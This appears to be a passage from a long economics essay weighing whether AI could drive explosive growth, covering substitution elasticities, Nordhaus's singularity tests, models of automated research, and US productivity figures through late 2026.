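There is little evidence on the right elasticity. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. The elasticity between tasks may be lower, because Young's estimate may also reflect firms replacing labour with capital by automating more tasks. An elasticity of 0.2 is therefore possible, but any citation of the 19 per cent figure should include the elasticity it assumes.

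The formula also holds the other half of the inputs fixed, as if the people whose work AI took over did nothing afterwards. If everything used in the automated half instead moved to the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, output would rise by 138 per cent, even with an elasticity of 0.2. This is an upper limit, because moving office workers to other tasks would not add land or factories. But some of them would find other work, so 19 per cent is probably too low for the long run.

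Most of the gain in output comes as the last costs become free. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output doubles each time the share of costs that is not yet free halves. With an elasticity of 0.2, each halving raises output by only 19 per cent, and output reaches ten times its original level only when 99.99 per cent of costs have become free.

### What the computing record shows

Jones found that IT's share of value added has long stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 per cent. If computing had been replacing other inputs on the scale a growth explosion requires, that share should have risen.

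To see how much, suppose that IT starts at 3 per cent of the economy and its price falls by 10 per cent a year relative to everything else. After 40 years its share would be:

| Elasticity | IT's share after 40 years |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.4 per cent |
| 1 | 3 per cent |
| 1.25 | 8 per cent |

The record looks most like an elasticity of substitution of about 1, higher than the values economists use in weak-link models. Jones nevertheless reads it as evidence for an elasticity below 1, because firms spent less on computers within each use as prices fell, and the spread of computers to new uses made up the difference.

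That reading is plausible, since a payroll department does not calculate its payroll a thousand times as often when calculation becomes a thousand times cheaper. It also means that the share is stable because two opposing forces balance, and a technology that spread to new tasks much faster than computers did could change it.

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates suggest that automating new tasks has contributed more to productivity growth than improving the machines used for tasks already automated. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines improved as fast as they really did, about 87 per cent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The exact percentage is not very reliable, because they used answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a step they themselves call "heroic".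 The direction of the result follows from weak links, since speeding up a machine that is already fast at one task adds little to output when slower tasks hold it back.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus wanted to track over time whether growth was heading for an explosion, so he looked for signs of one in consumers' spending and firms' use of inputs.

On the demand side, growth speeds up if consumers shift their spending towards whatever is getting cheaper fastest. Nordhaus calls this reverse of Baumol's cost disease "growth euphoria". It cannot produce unlimited growth, because the economy's growth rate can only approach that of its fastest-improving industry, and only substitution in production can raise growth beyond that rate.

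He tested the demand side with US data on 89 kinds of consumer spending going back to 1929. Over the whole period to 2012, a product whose relative price fell by 10 per cent lost about 4.5 per cent of its share of spending. From 1990 to 2013 the pattern reversed slightly, though the evidence is weak. Overall, the effect slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, so he counted this test as negative.

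Information products did somewhat better. Between 1990 and 2012 the relative price of consumers' information equipment fell by 21.1 per cent a year, and its share of spending grew by 4.7 per cent a year. But photographic equipment lost share even though it also became cheaper, and Nordhaus found no consistent pattern across the six information products he examined.

Nordhaus used six supply-side tests in 2015. For each, the table gives the sign he would expect to see before a growth explosion.

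| Expected sign | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth drifted slightly downwards between 1949 and 2014, averaging 1.3 per cent a year | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.4 per cent a year in 1960–90, 1.5 in 1990–2000, 0.5 in 2000–12 | Negative |
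| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | 4.6 per cent in 1960, 9.1 in 1990, 10.1 in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages accelerate | 2.3 per cent a year in 1960–90, 2.6 in 1990–2000, 1.5 in 2000–13 (private business) | Negative |

He defined a singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year and used that threshold to estimate dates for the two positive results. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If capital's share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

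In a 2017 revision he dropped the tests for wages and the prices of capital goods and added two others, one of them for hidden productivity gains. If statisticians were missing large improvements in IT, industries that use IT would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their TFP growth would speed up. There was no general speed-up between 1987 and 2014, so this test was also negative.

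The other new test was of the elasticity itself, and the result was ambiguous. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour ranged from 0.7 to about 1.25. His own estimate was 1.08, or 0.66 if he allowed for a steady trend in technology. For information capital, he compared changes in each asset's share of the capital stock with changes in its price. On that measure, the elasticity for computers was 1.05 in 1989–2000 but only 0.60 in 2000–15, while for software it fell from 3.64 to 1.25. However, the computer and software figures measure how readily these assets replace other capital, such as filing cabinets or lorries, whereas an explosion requires them to replace people.

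Both positive results are weaker than they look. Nordhaus notes that mismeasurement and housing may account for much of the rise in capital's share. His measure of information capital also includes research and development and entertainment, which are mostly not computing. The share of information processing equipment and software alone barely rose, from 5.2 per cent of the capital stock in 1990 to 5.3 per cent in 2012.

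His dates deserve little confidence either, since he got them by extending past trends, which an explosion would by definition break. He called this a "primitive exercise". The tests are better evidence that no explosion had begun by 2015 than of when one might begin.

Most of his data end between 2012 and 2015, before firms began spending heavily on AI. That spending could raise information capital's share of the capital stock and lift the measured elasticity for computers back above 1. Either change alone would be weak evidence, because firms may be buying equipment well before any gain from using it. A lasting rise in productivity growth would be stronger evidence, though it could have other causes. If capital's share of income also rose, that would strengthen the case that machines were replacing people.

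### If machines replaced the last worker

Optimists reasonably reply that the past evidence describes an economy in which people still did a large part of the work. In the formula, only the tasks people still do limit output. If machines take over all of those too, that limit disappears and the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks cannot easily replace one another, but a machine can completely replace a person within a single task. How easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole therefore depends on how many tasks machines can do. This means that a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, estimated from past data, does not rule out a later growth explosion.

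Korinek and Suh use a similar model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by how much computation they take. Machines can do every task below a threshold, people have to do the rest, and the threshold rises as technology improves. A steadily rising threshold will eventually pass every task if there is a limit to how much computation a task can take, but if there is no limit, some work will always be left for people.

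Nordhaus agrees that replacing the last person differs from earlier automation. Output per pilot doubles when an airline goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. But the example can mislead, because the aircraft still needs fuel, maintenance and a runway. If the pilot accounted for 5 per cent of the cost of the flight, replacing him with free software would save 5 per cent. Growth explodes only if the last person is replaced throughout the economy, including in the factories that make the aircraft.

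Nordhaus also considers the idea that people will stay ahead of machines by moving to new kinds of work, as they have so far. This would no longer be possible if machines could learn new tasks faster than people invented them. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of computer science, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person could, but that productivity growth would not speed up greatly. Nordhaus thinks that if the first claim were true, the second would probably be false.

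Land, energy and raw materials could still limit output in an economy without workers. Nordhaus replies that technology can sharply reduce how much of them production needs. The energy required for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. But computing is exceptional. Making a tonne of steel or a hot meal takes a certain minimum of energy, and the progress in chips is no reason to expect similar gains in either.

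Some work may also stay with people because customers want it to. Nordhaus mentions reading bedtime stories to children and choosing presidential candidates. If the elasticity is below 1, cost disease means that even a small amount of such work could eventually hold growth back, but people could become many times richer first. In the table above, making 99 per cent of costs free multiplies output by 100 with an elasticity of 0.5. Over 30 years, that would be average growth of 16.6 per cent a year.

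*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. The theory is consistent with both views, and much of the dispute is about how long the last weak links will remain.

### What would have to go right

Moll and Imas accept that automation could cause an explosion in theory. They show that even a standard textbook growth model can produce one, given parameter values that look harmless. They are also very optimistic about what AI will be able to do. But they list five assumptions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years:

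1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they turn instead to things that still require human contact, messy work or scarce materials, those things will hold growth back.
3. Someone is able to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

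The first two are the weak-link condition applied to production and to demand. The third is easy to overlook because growth models usually assume it. In Nordhaus's model, for example, people save and invest a fixed share of output, whoever earns it. In practice, if wages fell behind and most income went to a few owners, firms might doubt that they could sell enough to justify new factories. This is a real risk, but governments could reduce it by redistributing income, and investors could build machines to make more machines.

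As for the fourth assumption, serious cyberattacks could interrupt rapid growth, but they would have to be very destructive and keep recurring to prevent it. The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth explodes even though technology improves at a constant 10 per cent a year. But this takes about 70 years, and an explosion within 15 years is much harder to imagine without faster progress in technology.

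Moll and Imas recommend thinking about future income before thinking about growth rates. For Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years, growth would have to average 4.7 per cent a year. For them to be ten times as rich, it would have to average 16.6 per cent. This is a useful check on casual forecasts, since few people who predict double-digit growth describe an economy ten times the size of today's. It is a weaker argument that such growth won't happen, because a tenfold rise would seem implausible to most people whether or not machines could produce it.

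Moll and Imas have also bet that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could still win if growth reached 12 per cent in 2032, although they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely.

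## Whether computing can speed up research enough to cause an explosion

Nordhaus's simulated economy takes about 70 years to explode because its technology improves at a constant rate. An explosion could come much sooner if technological progress accelerated, which might happen if computers did research. New ideas would raise output and improve computers, and better computers would produce new ideas faster.

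### The idea production function

Economists describe how research advances technology with an idea production function. Charles Jones introduced the most widely used version in 1995, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI. It can be written as:

> Growth rate of technology = d × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

The constant d measures research productivity. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

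Growth therefore fades if the number of researchers is fixed. If their number grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate λn/β. For example, if λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year, technology eventually grows by 1 per cent a year.

Now suppose computers do all the research, and the amount they can do rises in proportion to the level of technology. Doubling technology then multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows three doublings of technology when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes ten years.

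| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Second doubling | 7.1 years | 10 years | 14.1 years |
| Third doubling | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Growth | Accelerates | Stays steady | Fades |

When β is 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 34 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. But the equation could describe many doublings before some limit stops them.

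The equation also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible when AI could vastly increase the number of "researchers", because a project can be split into only so many useful tasks. Its author still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

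### More people, more ideas

For most of history, more ideas meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and found that, over the past million years, the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

Kremer also compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Ranking them by technology in 1500 gives the same order as ranking them by population in 10,000 BC. A perfect match would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But population may not be the cause, since Eurasia, for example, also had better plants and animals to domesticate.

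Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) reviews this evidence for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In the data he uses, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. His colleague David Roodman fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median forecast for the first year of growth above 30 per cent is 2043, with an 80 per cent range of 2034 to 2065.

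However, the loop broke in rich countries around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even though incomes were rising. Extra output then made people richer and better educated, but no longer led to more people. Growth of income per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and Roodman's model overestimates growth since 1960. Extrapolating from the earlier period therefore gives a poor forecast unless something restores the loop.

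Roodman's model also underestimates how fast growth rose around the industrial revolution. That fits better with the economist Robin Hanson's description of history as a series of distinct growth modes (foraging, farming and industry). On his view, another jump is possible, but the historical record would be little help in predicting when. Estimates of ancient output are too uncertain to settle which view is right.

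### Davidson's estimate

Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, because an economy could buy more AI systems in a way that it cannot buy more people. If these systems could do all the work that people do, including research, more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

He asks whether growth will become explosive by 2100, using the common threshold of 30 per cent a year. He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause an explosion at more than one third. Together these give a probability of explosive growth of more than 10 per cent. Both estimates are personal judgements, and the first dates from before ChatGPT. Someone who is now certain that such AI will arrive this century would get a probability of more than one third from the same reasoning.

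One objection is that growth of 30 per cent is unprecedented. Davidson replies that growth rates of 0.3 per cent and 3 per cent were also unprecedented when they first happened. His reply is a good reason not to rule out an explosion, but it isn't evidence that one is near.

He takes bottlenecks more seriously, including regulation, slow experiments and essential tasks that machines cannot do. But he points out that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018, that some businesses grow by 30 per cent a year, and that one country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough. Whether one country would be enough depends on its size. If a country with 1 per cent of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would need about 20 years to match the rest of the world's output. A country with a quarter of world output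 would need about five.

Davidson also accepts that the absence of warning signs in Nordhaus's tests is a reason to doubt that an explosion will come within about 20 years of his own report. Economists in a survey he cites were more sceptical, and all of them thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, so it is weak evidence about what they would think of Davidson's argument.

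Davidson expects growth to slow if AI does not replace researchers. Population growth is falling, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. In the idea production function, slower growth in the number of researchers eventually slows the growth of technology.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to keep progress going. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, they estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

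The chip figures imply a low value of β, although they are often cited as evidence against an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore required only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before, which makes β about 0.2 if λ is 1. If chips did all the research on better chips, and chips twice as dense could do twice as much research, each doubling would take a little over half as long as the last.

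The evidence for the whole economy is much less favourable to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3, based on the same study. At that value, research effort has to rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate. An explosion in chip design could therefore happen without an explosion in economic output.

Davidson replies that machines could overcome even steeply diminishing returns if they replaced workers throughout the economy. Each improvement in technology would then let the economy build machines faster, so the amount of research could grow at an increasing rate. This argument depends on automating production as well as research. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

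### What computers have already done for research

Computers have automated a lot of research since the 1950s, yet the long-run growth rate has not risen. Jones, whom Conversable Economist quotes, makes the same point about scientific instruments and other earlier inventions. He argues that this is because research has weak links too. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

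Suppose a research project takes 12 months, six of them spent on calculations. If the calculations become instantaneous, the project takes six months, and a faster computer cannot shorten it any further. Researchers get twice as much done, but only once. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a one-time doubling of research effort eventually raises the level of technology by 26 per cent, after which growth returns to its old rate. (By this reasoning, even the microscope had only a level effect, unless instruments kept improving.)

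One would expect steady growth if computers took over only part of research. Computers may even have prevented a slowdown, since ideas were getting harder to find at the same time. The record of steady growth is strong evidence that cheaper calculation is not enough to speed up growth, but much weaker evidence about machines that could also choose the hypotheses and run the experiments.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

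Jones and Tonetti's model combines both routes to an explosion. People and machines carry out tasks, and new ideas make both more productive, but machines improve faster. Once a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, firms automate it. The economy spends part of its output on research, so automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas.

They fit the model to US data since 1950. They used ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks done by machines, which rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. These estimates imply that firms automated roughly 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

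*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of their February 2026 talk, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. Balsinde's March draft gives a wider range. The 87 per cent loss of TFP growth mentioned earlier is for private business as a whole. For five individual sectors, some measured only from 1987, the loss ranges from 20 per cent in computers to 57 per cent in motor vehicles.

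The private business figure falls to 57 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and rises above 100 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people. Automation probably contributed a lot to past growth, but "around half" is a rough guess.

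Jones and Tonetti simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. Either the past rate for private business continues, or machines across the whole economy improve at the computer industry's past rate. They also vary what happens to the last tasks that people do.

| | Private business record | Computer industry record |
|---|---|---|
| How fast machines gain on people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
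| Growth of income per person at the start | 2 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Growth later | 2.5 per cent in 2075 | Over 6 per cent in 2030, nearly 10 per cent in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explodes in about two centuries | Explodes before 2060 |
| If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Rises very slowly towards 19 per cent | Explodes before 2060 |
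| If 3 per cent of tasks always need people | Eventually falls to 0.5 per cent | Eventually falls to 0.5 per cent |

With the private business record, the three assumptions about the last tasks give almost identical results for 75 years. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth.

In slides from May 2026, Jones calls an updated version of the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere". In it, growth rises from 4.7 per cent to 7.3 per cent and then to 13 per cent by 2040. This case is not an upper limit, because machines improve more slowly than its name suggests. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, means growth of 41 per cent a year, whereas machines in the March draft improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

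The forecast also implies that income per person in the United States is now growing by more than 4 per cent a year, which is false. Its dates are best read as lengths of time. If machines throughout the economy began to improve as fast as those in the computer industry, an explosion would take about 40 years.

The results for the distant future depend on a single number, Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. It multiplies the effect of extra research on the stock of ideas by the effect of ideas on output, including the output from the additional machines that a richer economy builds. When people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth of income per person approaches:

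> Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 per cent, 0.90 gives only 9 per cent, and any value above 1 gives an explosion. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti fitted the same model to the historical record and got a value above 1. A small revision to Φ can therefore change the long-run forecast from steady growth to an explosion, or back. The forecast for the next few decades changed less, with a gain in income by 2060 of 19 per cent in January and 13 per cent in March.

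### Whether the past is a guide to the speed of automation

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, thinks automation will go much faster than in any of these simulations. He argues that AI became capable of general-purpose learning about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that may need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on.

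His strongest evidence is the non-profit evaluator METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. But those tasks are done on a computer, and much of the remaining work is physical. McCluskey expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, because their software already learns well and the other problems are mostly ordinary engineering. If he is right, people will stop being the weak links far sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

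Even that would not guarantee McCluskey's forecast of at least 30 per cent growth by 2040. He expects other limits, such as energy, to remain, and he has not run the model with his own assumptions. In the earlier example of an economy without workers, growth reached 30 per cent only once machines were about five times as productive.

Coey objects to the model's structure rather than its speeds. In the model, a new idea improves every task at once, but firms have strong incentives to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. Finally, AI may raise λ or lower β in the idea production function, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments.

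All of these changes would probably speed up growth, though Coey does not estimate by how much. The argument for directed research is the most persuasive, because such research would weaken the assumption that the hardest tasks stay hard. But incentives do not guarantee results, since hospitals and schools have had good reasons to raise productivity for decades and have made far less progress than chip makers.

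### Automated AI research and output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models separate research sectors, which avoids Coey's problem of treating all ideas alike. In the model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software, for instance, could help engineers design better chips. Higher output also funds more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

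In their simulation, which is based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 per cent in other sectors produces an explosion within six years. Weak links do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this result with those of Jones and Tonetti and of earlier models, in which weak links hold growth back.

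The six-year figure shows how powerful such feedback could be, but it comes from a simple simulation and is not a forecast for GDP. Economists do not yet have good estimates of how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) still left it to future research to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with feedback from the wider economy included.

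The time each round takes also matters for output. Ord, writing about AI capability, calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time, growth could still be very fast. The same reasoning applies to the economy. A new version of a program can spread within days, while a chip factory or a power station takes years to build. Software research could therefore accelerate sharply well before GDP growth did.

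## What the United States productivity figures since 2020 show

Many ordinary firms already use AI and have spent heavily on it, so it is reasonable to look for an effect in the productivity figures, even though an acceleration confined to AI research might take years to reach GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the latest figures on 5 November in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour in private business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

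| Annual growth, per cent | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Average since the end of 2019 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

In the previous business cycle, from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, output per hour grew by 1.5 per cent a year. Growth has since picked up by about 0.7 percentage points, but only to 2.2 per cent, the average since 1947.

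The pandemic makes part of this period hard to interpret. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, published in August 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Chad Syverson notes that measured productivity jumped and then fell back, and he thinks this swing was mostly spurious. When restaurants close, the average output per hour of those still working rises, although nobody has become more productive. But he also finds that productivity grew about 2.2 per cent a year from the middle of 2022, after the swing had ended, so the pickup isn't just an effect of the pandemic.

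### How far revisions move the figures

Erik Brynjolfsson announced a productivity take-off before the official productivity figure for 2025 was published. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. At the time, GDP seemed to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter. Strong output growth with few added workers implies higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that it had risen by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

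The first official figure, published in March, was 2.2 per cent (CME Group, *US: Productivity and Costs*), and the current figure is 2.3 per cent. Much of Brynjolfsson's error may have come from overestimating GDP growth. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows that, on current figures, GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.2 per cent in the fourth quarter. Replacing 3.7 per cent with 0.2 per cent lowers that quarter's output by about 0.9 per cent and the year's average output by about 0.2 per cent, which is half of the gap between his estimate and the latest figure.

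Estimates for single quarters have changed far more than those for whole years. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' early estimates, published in January for the third quarter and in March for the rest, with the November estimates.

| Growth of output per hour, per cent | Early 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | 4.9 | 4.5 |
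| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Even the average rate of productivity growth since the end of 2019 has changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 2.0 per cent a year in January, 2.2 per cent in March and 2.1 per cent in June, and now puts it at 2.2 per cent again.

The figure of 3.6 per cent for the latest quarter will probably change soon too. The Bureau calculated it when the official estimate of GDP growth for the quarter was 3.4 per cent, and BEA has since raised that estimate to 4.3 per cent. Nonfarm business makes up about 76 per cent of GDP, so if the whole upgrade belongs there and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth would be nearly 5 per cent for the quarter and about 2.4 per cent over the year. The next productivity release is due on 8 December.

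### Three ways for AI to enter the figures

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. But builders and electricians also work more hours, so output per hour hardly changes. AI raises GDP here by adding to demand, and the effect lasts only while construction continues.

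Once the servers are running, they raise labour productivity through capital deepening. If the company's customers learn to produce more from the same labour and capital, total factor productivity (TFP) rises too, which is the third route. A half-empty data centre would appear in the figures as capital deepening with weak TFP.

The demand effect appears in business spending on equipment, which rose at an annual rate of 21.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The upward revision to GDP growth came from consumer spending and business investment, most of it related to AI. However, much of the equipment is imported. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that real imports grew at an annual rate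 of 19.7 per cent in the same quarter, and attributes most of the widening trade deficit to computer chips and related products.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, produced the best-known estimate of the demand effect in September 2025. He calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software, about 4 per cent of GDP, accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Excluding it, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent. Furman thought the economy would still have grown without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more. His calculation doesn't subtract imports, so it overstates how much AI investment added to American production. It also measures only spending, so it can't show whether productivity rose.

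Evidence for capital deepening is weaker than the size of the AI boom suggests. The National Memo reports that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. In some parts of the country, businesses cannot find construction workers. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies finds that total capital input grew more slowly up to 2025 than in 2013–19. Some AI equipment therefore seems to have replaced other capital instead of adding to it. Capital per hour may still have risen faster than before, because growth in hours worked also slowed.

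If AI investment did raise capital per hour worked, the gain might not last. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that a temporary surge in investment can raise labour productivity without any improvement in innovation, and so give a misleading signal about long-run growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide to long-run growth than labour productivity.

Recent TFP growth has been low. The official estimate for private business in 2025 was 0.8 per cent. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. As Luck points out, this adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 per cent.

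Luck goes too far in concluding that almost nothing is left of the productivity boom after the adjustment. The 2.4 points between the two figures include capital deepening and any improvement in labour quality as well as harder work, and either of the first two could be large. A single year of adjusted TFP is also noisy. Still, if firms throughout the economy were already getting much more out of the same inputs, adjusted TFP should show it, and so far it doesn't.

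### When computers get dearer

In the late 1990s, rapidly falling computer prices led firms to buy far more computing. After decades of decline, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo. AI firms want more chips than manufacturers can supply.

A rise at that rate for a single quarter comes to only about 3 per cent. If it continued for a year, though, buyers would be in a very different position from those of 1995–99, when prices fell by about 27 per cent a year:

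| | Prices fall by 27 per cent a year | Prices rise by 13.1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that the same money buys a year later | 37 per cent more | 12 per cent less |
| Change in spending needed to buy 30 per cent more computing | Down 5 per cent | Up 47 per cent |

In the 1990s, an ordinary firm could rapidly increase its computing power on a flat budget. The growth of IT capital now depends on companies willing to spend much more every year, and that growth could stop quickly if their investors lost confidence.

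A dollar of computers also counts for less in growth accounting when computer prices rise. Oliner and Sichel's 1997 computer had to earn 68 per cent a year, half of it to make up for the falling price of new machines. If prices rose by 13 per cent instead, the owner would gain on the machine's resale value, and the required return would drop to 21 per cent (a net return of 4, plus 30 for ageing, minus 13). A dollar of computers would then have less than a third of its previous weight. Economists usually smooth price changes over several years, so a single quarter of rising prices makes little difference, but a few years of them would reduce the weight.

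The rise in computer prices also makes the productivity of computer makers harder to judge. Economists infer productivity growth from falling prices, so a price rise looks like a loss of efficiency, though this one more likely reflects scarcity and higher profit margins. Higher prices also complicate one of Nordhaus's tests, which treats a growing share of information capital as a sign that computing is replacing other inputs. Computers' share of spending can grow just because they cost more.

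AI could still become cheaper to use even as chip prices rise, because better software can keep reducing the computing needed for a task. The old mechanism could therefore continue through software, but it would be harder to follow in official data because software prices are among the hardest for statisticians to measure. More efficient models also help the economy only if firms find enough uses for them, whereas in the 1990s cheaper hardware raised IT capital almost automatically.

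### Whether AI explains the faster growth

Syverson thinks the timing is evidence that AI alone did not start the acceleration in productivity growth. Growth picked up in mid-2022, when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy and ChatGPT had not been released. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic ended, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. Syverson adds that AI could be contributing by now even if something else started the acceleration.

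One reply to the timing problem is that "AI" includes more than chatbots. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve theory with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, credits the machine learning of the 2010s and thinks generative AI is still too new to show up in the national figures. Andrew McAfee reports this view in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a February 2026 post. Rock's explanation fits the dates better but is hard to test, because machine learning had been spreading for years while productivity growth was slow. If he is right, the recent pickup is a delayed result of older technology and is not evidence about what newer AI systems will do.

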